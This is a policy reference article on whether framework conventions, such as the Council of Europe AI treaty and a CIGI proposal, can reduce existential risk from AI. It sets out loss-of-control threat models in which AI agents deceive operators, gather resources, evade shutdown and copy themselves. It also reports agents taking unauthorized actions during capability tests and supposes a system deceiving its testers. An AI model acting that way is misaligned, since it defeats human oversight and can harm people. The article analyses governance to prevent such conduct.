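# Framework conventions on AI, and whether broad international cooperation can reduce existential risk

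## What a framework convention is, and what one would have to do about existential risk

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims, principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later treaties called protocols. States have used the form mainly for environmental problems such as ozone depletion and climate change. Since 2024, several scholars have proposed one for artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that countries should explore the idea, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*.

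Much of the interest in a framework convention on AI comes from a fear that advanced AI could kill people on an enormous scale or permanently end human civilisation. A treaty can affect that risk only by changing what somebody does, usually a government or a company that builds AI systems. So it helps to begin with how a treaty becomes binding.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Its title makes almost no legal difference. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* of 1999 explains that binding treaties can be called conventions, protocols, charters or agreements, and that an agreement is binding if the states meant to create legal rights and duties. If they did not, the result is soft law, meaning declarations, codes and principles that states endorse without legal obligation. Governments often choose the word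 "declaration" to signal that they don't intend to be legally bound.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. States first negotiate a text and then adopt it. By default, every state that took part in the drafting must consent to the wording, but at an international conference two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. A state can therefore be outvoted on the wording, but this matters little because adoption does not bind any state to the treaty's main duties.

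States then sign the treaty. For a routine treaty between two countries, signing may be enough to bind them. Large multilateral treaties usually require ratification after signature, so signing commits a state to little. The signatory shows that it is willing to continue the process, and it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

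Ratification is the act by which a state that has signed a treaty accepts it as binding. Between signing and ratifying, a government may need to get its parliament's approval and pass the laws required to carry out the treaty. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. When it ratifies, a state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision for that state alone. The treaty can forbid reservations, and international law prohibits any that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If a clause is essential, the drafters should expressly forbid reservations to it.

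Even then, the treaty may not yet bind anyone, because it binds its parties only once it enters into force. The treaty itself normally sets the conditions for this, often a fixed number of ratifications followed by a waiting period. If it doesn't, every negotiating state must consent first. Some treaties also require that states of a certain category be among those that ratify. Such a requirement could keep an AI treaty from entering into force without any party able to build the most dangerous systems, but it could also let a few of those states block the treaty indefinitely. States that do not want to wait can agree to apply a treaty provisionally.

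Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. A treaty rule can eventually bind outside states by becoming customary international law, but the drafters of an agreement against an urgent danger should not count on that.

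### General treaty first, protocols later

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the legal researchers Villalobos and Maas describe a framework convention as the start of a "two-step regulatory process". They contrast it with the piecemeal approach, in which states write a separate treaty for each problem and set up no mechanism for further agreements.

The first step is the convention itself, which normally has at least three kinds of clause. One kind sets objectives for the convention and for whatever is later agreed under it. Another sets out broad commitments, such as taking "measures" or developing policies towards those objectives. These commitments are vague, but they bind the parties from the day the convention enters into force. A third kind creates a secretariat, which does the administrative work, and a Conference of the Parties, where the treaty's members meet regularly to review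 it and negotiate the next steps.

The second step is to adopt protocols, which set specific duties. Each protocol is legally a treaty itself, so it usually needs its own signatures, ratifications and entry into force. Most protocols are open only to states that have already joined the parent convention, but a state can join the convention and never accept a protocol. The number of parties to a framework convention is therefore a very poor guide to how many states have accepted specific limits.

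The ozone treaties show both steps. States could not agree on specific controls in 1985, so the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer provided for research, monitoring and scientific assessment but contained no binding cuts, according to the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer*. Canada signed on 22 March 1985 and became the first country to ratify, on 4 June 1986. The convention entered into force on 22 September 1988, according to the Government of Canada's *Ozone layer protection*, so even a treaty without binding cuts took three and a half years to take effect. The cuts came in the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987, which set timetables for phasing out ozone-depleting substances. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, according to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

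According to the United Nations guide, protocols of this kind make treaty-making simpler and faster, and Montreal is its example. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, counters that framework conventions and protocols are subject to the ordinary law of treaties, and so are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements. She is plainly right about the law, since a protocol has to go through the same legal steps as any other treaty. The Canadian account suggests another reason for Montreal's speed. Earlier talks had stalled over doubts about the science, but in the two years between the convention and the protocol, scientists and governments reached a consensus on the nature of the threat. The convention supported that research, but it could not guarantee what the research would find or how governments would respond. Protocols to the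 climate and biodiversity conventions, which have the same two-step form, took a decade or more to enter into force.

Villalobos and Maas note that some conventions are hybrids, which set detailed duties where states already agree and leave the rest to later protocols. They recommend this design for AI.

### The two kinds of risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of death or damage on a very large scale, from which humanity could still recover. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from a Canadian think tank, describes this scale as trillions of dollars in economic damage and millions or even billions of deaths.

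*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk as the risk of either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for a desirable future. The second outcome would not require anyone to die. For example, a world in which people live comfortably but can never again decide anything important would probably qualify.

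Writers on AI do not always distinguish existential risks from lesser catastrophic ones, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues use "global catastrophic risk" for both. The difference matters because a treaty can usually be strengthened as its parties learn more. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, for example, can speed up the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals in response to new scientific assessments, without going back through national ratification. Survivors of a lesser AI catastrophe could likewise work out what went wrong and write stricter rules. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be left to revise the treaty, or the survivors would lack the power to, so the rules have to be strong enough to prevent the first one.

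### Three routes from AI to disaster

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues start with the agents that developers are building, which are AI systems that make plans and pursue goals with little supervision. If the developers specify a system's goals badly, or fail to limit its actions, the system may deceive its operators, gather resources and evade attempts to shut it down. Shutting it down could also be hard if financial markets depended on it, or if it copied itself faster than the operators could delete the copies. The extreme case is superintelligence, an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Loss of control would be a catastrophe in the sense above if people regained control after heavy losses, and existential if a system eliminated humanity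 or shut it out of power permanently.

People could misuse AI to develop weapons of mass destruction even if it always followed instructions. The main worries are engineered pathogens and cyberweapons that could disrupt critical infrastructure worldwide. AI also expands the range of people who could cause such harm to include terrorist groups, organised criminals and the merely careless. AI will help defenders too, though Cass-Beggs and colleagues doubt that defence will always keep pace. Misuse is primarily a catastrophic risk, because even a severe pandemic would probably leave survivors. It would be existential only if nobody survived or the survivors could never rebuild.

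The gradual displacement of human decision-making involves no malicious actor and perhaps no single event. Firms and governments hand tasks to AI systems because the systems do them faster, more cheaply and more reliably, and after enough of these decisions people no longer run the institutions they depend on. Cass-Beggs and colleagues warn in their introduction that AI could replace humans in more and more core functions and eventually supersede them as the dominant actors in society. But when they discuss catastrophic risks, they leave gradual displacement to a footnote and concentrate on the other two routes, which they regard as particularly clear. That choice is understandable, because each step towards displacement may be legal, profitable and sensible on its own, which leaves a drafter no obvious act to prohibit. Singapore also lists three dangers, but its third is economic, social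 and political upheaval, which is broader than displacement and which societies can recover from.

How close any of this is remains disputed. AI systems had matched or passed human performance on a widening range of cognitive tasks by 2024, and by September 2026 company leaders, safety researchers and lawmakers were warning that capabilities were growing faster than people's ability to manage them safely, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. There is no scientific consensus on the size of the existential risk; Druzin and colleagues write that most of the experts who warn of it do not claim that it is probable, only that nobody can dismiss it. In 2024, Cass-Beggs and colleagues called the uncertainty about timing high, and saw a small possibility that systems posing global risks would arrive within a few years.

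### Five conditions for a treaty that lowers the risk

An agreement can fail at several points between the drafting of a treaty and a reduction in risk. The five conditions below help identify those points. They are this reference's own and do not come from treaty law or from any of the proposals. An agreement has to meet all five to lower catastrophic or existential risk by restricting what people do with AI.

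1. It names the dangerous activity. "Safe and beneficial AI" is an aim, and a government can endorse it and change nothing. A rule against a described kind of training, system or use gives an official something to refuse.
2. It binds those able to do it. States are the parties to a treaty, so the ones with capable developers on their territory have to join, and have to impose the rule on those developers.
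3. It makes breaches detectable. This is the work of verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement.
4. It makes them costly. A state or company that breaks the rule has to expect to lose more than it gains.
5. It takes effect in time, which means before someone builds the system in question, and not merely before the next conference.

The Montreal Protocol is a useful comparison. It covers nearly 100 specific chemicals, and practically every country is now a party. Parties must report their production, imports and exports each year, and a committee reviews the reports. They may not trade the listed substances with countries outside the protocol, so countries that stay out lose that trade. The phase-outs began while the ozone layer could still recover.

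The conditions form a chain because each one depends on the others. Detection and cost show this most clearly. Suppose a government expects to gain G from secretly building a forbidden system, that others would catch it with probability p, and that they would then impose a cost C. The threat deters only if

p × C > G

If the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain to deter a breach. No penalty is large enough if p is zero, and even perfect monitoring won't deter anyone if C is zero. The inequality doesn't apply at all if the treaty never defined a breach or the government in question never joined. A treaty that meets the other four conditions five years after the dangerous system has escaped control does nothing about that system. Partial success still helps, since a rule that binds half of the capable developers may slow the whole field down.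 But meeting one condition well cannot make up for failing another. For example, a hundred more ratifications from states with no advanced AI industry would not replace ratification by a state that has one.

One reasonable objection is that if an uncontrolled AI system would kill its makers along with everyone else, then G is negative, and a well-informed government would hold back without inspectors or penalties. Cass-Beggs and colleagues rely partly on this shared interest when they argue that a protocol on safety might be easier to agree than one on other subjects. Yet they also expect states to have strong incentives to seek an advantage by breaking joint commitments, so they want agreements that others can verify and enforce. These positions are compatible, because a government that thinks the danger is remote and the prize enormous will see a large positive G, whatever its neighbours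 believe. The conditions on detection and cost are meant for such a government.

The objection does show that the five conditions are incomplete. They test whether a restriction would work, but an agreement may lower risk without restricting anything. Shared science can do this by changing what governments believe about G, much as ozone research changed minds before there were any cuts. CNA reports that Singapore suggested beginning with a common understanding of capabilities and risks, comparable testing methods, and quick reporting of serious incidents across borders. But the chance of losing control of a system that does not yet exist is much harder to measure than ozone in the atmosphere, so scientific agreement may come more slowly than it did for ozone, or not at all.

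Crisis contacts between governments might keep an accident from turning into a war. If an AI system attacked a foreign power grid without anyone's order, the government on whose territory it ran could tell the victim that nobody had ordered the attack, and offer help, before the victim decided to retaliate. The call would not undo the attack or make the next system any safer. It would also do little about a superintelligence that nobody could switch off, and nothing about gradual displacement, which may never produce a single crisis that prompts a call.

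## What the existing convention and the leading framework proposal cover

One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty imposes legal duties, but its drafters were much more concerned with discrimination, surveillance and unfair decisions than with extinction. The proposal that Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote the same year for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) does address global catastrophes, but nobody has negotiated it yet.

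The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It began examining AI's effects on society in the mid-2010s and started considering a legal framework in 2019, according to Hoxtell's (2025) study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. Serious negotiations began only in spring 2023, after the EU's member states gave the European Commission a mandate, and ended in March 2024. Eleven non-member states also took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan, but China, India and Russia did not.

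### What the convention requires

Article 1 sets the aim that activities within the lifecycle of AI systems should be fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The lifecycle runs from design to retirement, with stages such as data collection, model building, testing, supply and monitoring, according to the Explanatory Report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty. The report is a good guide to what the drafters meant, though it is not an authoritative interpretation.

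Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that may influence physical or virtual environments. The drafters took this wording from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, so that different laws would use the same terms. They also wanted to separate AI from simpler software that only follows rules written by people. The definition serves both purposes adequately, but it includes no measure of capability or training computation that would distinguish a program that scores loan applications from a frontier model.

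Most of the duties require each party to "adopt or maintain measures" to achieve some result. According to the Explanatory Report, a state can comply through laws it already has, and its measures can include administrative steps and non-binding guidance. The words "or maintain" therefore allow a government with adequate laws to ratify the convention without changing anything. The drafters intended to make states apply their existing human rights obligations to AI, not to create new ones.

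Articles 7 to 13 set out the principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Neither of the last two articles obliges a developer to show that a system is safe. Under the article on reliability, parties take measures "as appropriate", and these "could include" requirements on quality and security. The article on safe innovation calls on governments to enable supervised environments in which developers can experiment.

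The provisions on remedies are firmer. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system that rejects an application for housing benefit. Under Article 14, the state must ensure that the system is documented, that the applicant can get enough information to contest the decision, and that she can complain to a competent authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards and, where appropriate, notice that she is dealing with a machine. These rights are useful to the applicant, but they help identifiable people after a harm has occurred, so they would do very little about an engineered pathogen or a system that had escaped its operators.

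Article 16 comes closest to catastrophic risk. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must:

- take account of how severe and how probable an impact is;
- apply repeatedly throughout a system's life;
- include monitoring and documentation;
- require testing, where appropriate, before first use and after significant changes.

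A lawyer could read Article 16 broadly. An engineered pandemic would kill people, so a system that could help design one has a potential impact on the right to life. States must also weigh severity alongside probability, so even an unlikely disaster could justify strict measures. Article 16 allows this reading but doesn't require it. It doesn't list dangerous capabilities, define an unacceptable level of risk, or require a developer to stop if its system fails a test, so each state decides these matters for itself.

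Paragraph 4 of the same article requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures against "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government decides for itself what to ban and may ban nothing, so "red lines", the Council of Europe's term for these bans on its website, is too strong. The paragraph also covers only uses of AI. It could lead a government to ban facial recognition in public squares, but it does not require any government to consider banning the training of a system that nobody could control.

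### Companies, security and research

A handful of companies make most of the important decisions about advanced AI, so the convention's treatment of the private sector matters a great deal. Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it declares whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can amend the declaration at any time.

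Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, which its declaration does not specify.

Governments argued hard over this clause. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and to let states opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only on public-sector use of AI, because the Biden administration had little legal authority to regulate private AI and Congress was still debating what to do. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. It largely prevailed, but the Commission secured the requirement that states declare their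 approach.

Hoxtell describes the result as an exemption for most private-sector activity, which is slightly too strong because every party must do something about the risks that companies create. But each state takes whatever measures it considers appropriate, so the duty is hard to breach. Companies seem to have worried little about it. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the talks, and private-sector attendance at the plenary meetings fell considerably after a consolidated draft came out in July 2023.

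The convention excludes national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law. The Americans argued for covering national security, partly because governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, would then have to accept limits on their security services to join. The EU could not agree because its member states had insisted on excluding military, defence and security uses from the AI Act.

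The American tactic made sense for a treaty among democracies but would be a bad one for a treaty against existential risk. Developers in the United States and China build most of the most capable general-purpose models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), so an agreement that shuts China out would not bind one of the two countries that matter most. The exemption that replaced the American proposal also leaves military work on cyberweapons and autonomous systems outside the treaty, regardless of which countries join.

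The convention also largely exempts research. It does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Civil society groups wanted clear obligations from the design stage onwards. Government officials replied that the risks to rights arise when people use AI, and they feared that prescriptive rules on research would stifle innovation.

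The officials' view makes sense for a hiring tool, which cannot discriminate against applicants until an employer uses it. But it is a poor fit for loss of control, because a capable system could act against its developer's intentions before release. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorized action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

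Tests of that kind would probably fall within the convention, since they could interfere with people's rights. But the exception is useful only once somebody recognises the danger, and the developer will usually know first. A government with no duty to supervise training may learn of the problem only after the system has done harm.

### Meetings, reports and shared information

Article 23 creates a Conference of the Parties, which can consider amendments and additions to the treaty, recommend how to interpret it, exchange information on legal and technical developments, and help parties settle disputes amicably. It has no power to inspect data centres or punish parties. Under Article 24, each party must report on what it has done within two years of joining and periodically after that, so the conference will depend heavily on what governments choose to disclose. The treaty also requires national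 supervisory bodies, but Hoxtell expects that some smaller states will lack the resources to make them effective and that some larger ones may do the minimum.

The convention's most useful provision for reducing existential risk may be Article 25, which requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research and in the private sector. This duty applies despite the convention's research exemption. For example, if Norwegian researchers found that a system in training was deceiving its testers, Norway would have a legal basis for warning the other parties. But Norway would have no deadline for doing so, and the convention only encourages parties to involve states outside the treaty, even though one of those states might well be developing the system's next version.

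The preamble recognises the convention's "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues, so the parties could in principle add a protocol on frontier models. They would have to build it on a treaty whose purpose, according to the Explanatory Report, is limited to the Council of Europe's mandate. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that this institutional setting affected how the treaty covers public authorities and companies. States elsewhere can apply to join, but LexBlog reports that their entry needs unanimous approval, so a single objection could keep out a state whose participation was essential.

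### Why none of the duties is aimed at general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents, can perform many different tasks, and developers can build many different products on them. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. They distinguish between governing models by their capabilities and governing applications by their uses. The convention mostly takes the second approach.

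The convention's definition has no separate category for models. Article 16 directs states to consider the "context and intended use" of a system, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. A developer largely determines the model's capabilities in training, and every product built on the model inherits them. An assessment of one product, such as a tutoring service, could find nothing wrong even if the same model could help someone design a pathogen. The developer is normally a private company. The research exemption covers much of its work before release, and the rules after release depend on how its government has chosen to deal with companies.

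Cass-Beggs and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2024 that the convention potentially applies to the development of frontier models. A state could use its general duties under the convention as the basis for a strict law on frontier models, or for a law that never mentions them.

States' actions so far give little reason for optimism. In the twenty jurisdictions, only 22 percent of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. The EU has special rules for general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, but they come from the AI Act and would apply even without the convention.

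### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention was not yet in force in September 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. Overheid.nl lists 21 signatories, most recently Albania on 15 June 2026, and one ratification. The EU made that ratification on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

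The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three member-state ratifications required. No EU country has signed individually. The three could most easily come from the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed, which include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The Council of Europe advertises that the signatories include all members of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. This is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy.

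Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law", as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in September 2026. It is hard law because it is a treaty rather than a recommendation or a code of ethics. In practice, it has so far served mainly as a signal, because its institutions have not begun to work. Governments that sign can present themselves as supporters of the first binding AI treaty without having to make immediate and detailed changes to their own laws. However, a signature has some legal weight even before ratification.

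Less cynical explanations for the delay include the parliamentary votes, consultation between ministries and checks on legal compatibility that Portfolio mentions. North Macedonia, for example, signed in May 2026 and planned to analyse the convention and align its national law before ratifying, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Two years is not especially long for a treaty, and the ozone convention of 1985 took longer to enter into force. Governments may also worry that the Conference of the Parties would gradually narrow their freedom to regulate AI, particularly if their competitors stayed out.

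The fact that the EU is the one ratifier is better evidence for Jimoh's reading than the delay. The EU had already adopted the AI Act, and its negotiators knew that compliance with the act would satisfy the convention, so it had to change very little to ratify. Jimoh's reading will look right if the next ratifications also come from governments that have to change almost nothing, and too harsh if a state passes a demanding new law in order to ratify.

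Hoxtell finds the convention fairly robust, meaning able to survive political and technological change. The drafters used broad, technology-neutral principles that should not need amendment whenever AI advances, and they left states free to apply them through different legal systems. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime has a similar design and has stayed relevant for decades. Hoxtell expects the AI convention to be less effective at achieving its goals, mainly because of how it treats companies and national security. He also expects states to apply its broad principles unevenly. To reduce the unevenness, the Council of Europe offers a voluntary method, HUDERIA, for assessing AI's effects on human rights.

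Many of the negotiators, including the Commission and many EU governments, deliberately chose wide participation over an ambitious text that few states would accept. So far, this has worked out badly with the United States. The drafters weakened the rules on companies so that it could sign, and it did, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. The weaker rules remain in the text for every other party. The text is also technology-neutral so that it can last for decades without amendment. It can therefore hardly contain a compute threshold or a list of dangerous capabilities, since both would soon need updating.

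### The CIGI proposal

Cass-Beggs and colleagues start from problems that one government cannot solve alone, and they include the future of humanity among them. Their Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges would have the general aim of "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI on behalf of all humanity. Under it come three objectives, and the proposal groups nine possible protocols, lettered A to I, around them:

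- Sharing the benefits of AI. Protocols could cover access to safe AI tools and skills (A), the use of AI to produce global public goods (B), and the fair distribution of AI's economic gains (C).
- Reducing global risks. Protocols could cover public safety, including weaponisation and loss of control (D), concentration of power over AI (E), highly persuasive AI and freedom of thought (F), and military uses (G).
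- Making legitimate decisions. Protocols could cover decisions about future AI that affect everyone (H), and worldwide reflection on the possible arrival of human-level or sentient AI (I).

The list is illustrative. According to the proposal, existing agreements may already cover some of these subjects, and others may belong in separate treaties.

The case for the first objective is that markets will not spread the benefits of AI widely enough. Only 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 percent in Europe, so many people could not use AI tools even if the tools were free. Companies also have too little incentive to produce goods such as vaccines and green technologies for everyone. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that governments should agree early on how to distribute the gains, because people are more willing to promise a share of wealth that nobody has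 yet earned. They cite an earlier idea, the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to donating profits above a very high level, such as one percent of world economic output.

The risk objective includes military AI, which the Council of Europe convention excludes. Protocol D would be among the first protocols negotiated and would contain the strictest rules. Its tiers would range from no coordinated restrictions to a ban on developing systems of unacceptable risk until they can be made safe enough.

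The objective on decisions, like the bans and licences, is relevant to existential risk. A small number of people in a few companies decide whether to build systems that vastly surpass human abilities. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that these people lack the legitimacy to impose such risks on the whole world. The proposal also raises the question of when humanity should hand oversight of critical systems to AI, which is closely related to the danger of gradual displacement.

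Council of Europe principles such as dignity, privacy and equality concern how AI systems affect individuals, whereas most of the CIGI principles concern how states should cooperate. Under the CIGI principles, joint action should be proportionate to the problem, strong enough to achieve its purpose and ready for the worst case, while intruding on national sovereignty as little as possible. These aims can conflict. An inspection regime strong enough for the worst case would intrude a great deal on sovereignty, and the principles do not specify which aim should take priority.

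A broad convention would give states with no advanced AI industry a reason to join by offering them access and income. But because the protocols are separate, a state could accept those on benefits and decline the one on safety. Negotiating nine protocols could also divide the same diplomats' time. Cass-Beggs and colleagues answer that governments can pursue several negotiations in parallel, and that the two-step form allows urgent protocols to go first. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the governments whose agreement matters most will want the safety protocol as early as its advocates do.

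To speed up agreement, the proposal suggests that the convention might create only a Conference of the Parties and leave other institutions to the protocols. If governments signed that convention and never adopted any protocols, they would have shared aims and regular meetings but no limit on any AI system.

### Common and missing elements

The table compares the Council of Europe convention with the CIGI framework and excludes the proposed protocols unless noted. Both texts include principles and institutions. Benefit sharing is central to the CIGI proposal, but the Council of Europe convention does not require it. The last four rows list the elements that would do most to specify a dangerous activity, detect breaches and penalize them. The CIGI proposal leaves these to the safety protocol and acknowledges that the monitoring and enforcement procedures need further development.

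| Element | Council of Europe convention | Framework proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Yes, mainly on how AI affects people | Yes, mainly on how states cooperate |
| Capacity building | Digital skills at home; encouragement to help non-parties comply | An objective, with a possible protocol on access and skills |
| Benefit sharing | No duty | An objective, with a possible protocol |
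| Information exchange | A duty, "as appropriate" | Discussion among the parties; details left open |
| Risk assessment | A duty on states, focused on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Left to the safety protocol |
| Institutions | Conference of the Parties, with the Council of Europe's secretariat | Conference of the Parties; others left to protocols |
| Prohibitions | None; each state considers bans on certain uses | None; possible in the safety protocol |
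| Thresholds | None | None; risk tiers possible in the safety protocol |
| Inspection | None by an international body; states report on themselves | None; monitoring of AI facilities possible in the safety protocol |
| Penalties | None at the international level | None specified |

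## What governments, the UN and AI companies called for in 2026

Neither the Council of Europe convention nor the CIGI proposal sets limits on frontier models. During 2026, many leaders asked for further international action. At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Most of the year's calls were for governments and companies to test systems, share information or help poorer countries. Few were for binding rules, and only the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, is reported to have set a deadline.

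| Call | Addressed to | Request | Reported deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, 12 September | AI companies and governments | Outside evaluators inside companies, a coordinated pace of development, global cooperation | None |
| Declaration led by Finland and Norway, September | Governments | Binding international oversight of frontier models | None |
| Singapore, 26 September | UN member states | Exploring a framework convention, among other options | None |
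| Paris Call for AI Security, 9 November | Governments and companies that sign | Independent evaluation, incident warnings, clearer responsibilities | None |
| Guterres, 23 November | UN member states | A risk management framework with independent oversight | Within a year |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November | Governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations | Investment in poorer countries' AI capacity | None |
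| Russia's draft resolution, 24 November | UN member states | Support for UN discussions and wider access to AI | None |

### The scientific panel and the first Global Dialogue

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, approved the 40 members of an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve for three years. They study AI's effects and risks but can't impose rules.

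The United States still objected. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at its UN mission, called the panel a major overreach of the UN's mandate and said her government would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. A government that doesn't want rules on AI has some reason to resist even a group of scientists who write reports, because in the ozone treaties research came first and cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals followed.

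*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the panel warned in July that the evidence governments need to write rules could arrive too late to be useful. Guterres later summarised the panel's first report as showing that "AI guardrails are trailing capabilities" (Radio Generation, *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*). If the panel is right about the evidence, governments may have to negotiate a treaty on AI before scientists agree on the danger, and a sceptical government could then fairly object that the danger was unproven.

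The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN discussion forum, met in Geneva the same month. Its next meeting is due in 2027. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the Dialogue's work on safe and secure AI, wrote in September that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already existed (Finlay 2026, *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*).

After the Dialogue, the UN launched a separate AI for Good Global Commission to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. It has no power to make rules. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but neither the US nor the Chinese government belongs to it. Critics complained in an open letter that it had no members from civil society or universities. The UN modelled it on a broadband commission set up in 2010. After 15 years of that commission's advocacy,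 a quarter of the world's population is still offline, which suggests that a voluntary body can achieve only a limited amount by persuasion.

People close to the UN were pessimistic in Geneva about the prospects for a treaty. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Anja Kaspersen of the engineers' association IEEE thought it would be difficult to get a treaty before the 2027 Dialogue.

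Several of them put more hope in technical standards. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a recommendation on how to benchmark foundation, or general-purpose, models. At the Geneva summit an international initiative began developing a testing system around it, with a Chinese state-backed research academy leading the work. Comparable tests would be useful to almost any later agreement, since governments can't easily set a common limit if they measure different things. But, as Stokel-Walker points out, whoever writes the benchmarks also decides what counts as safe. And while a standard specifies how developers should run a test, somebody else still has to decide what happens when a model fails it.

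### Appeals and promises from AI companies

On 12 September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside AI developers, coordinating how fast the industry advances, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

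A company can take the first step alone. This step also addresses a weakness of the Council of Europe convention, which largely exempts research, because an evaluator working inside a company could see a dangerous result during training, before the company releases anything. How useful this is depends on what the evaluator may examine and whom she may tell.

The second step depends on competitors, who disagreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favoured continued investment and fast development, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. If two developers slow down and a third does not, the third gains an advantage, and the first two will find it harder to justify their restraint to investors. This is a familiar argument for government rules, which would apply to all three.

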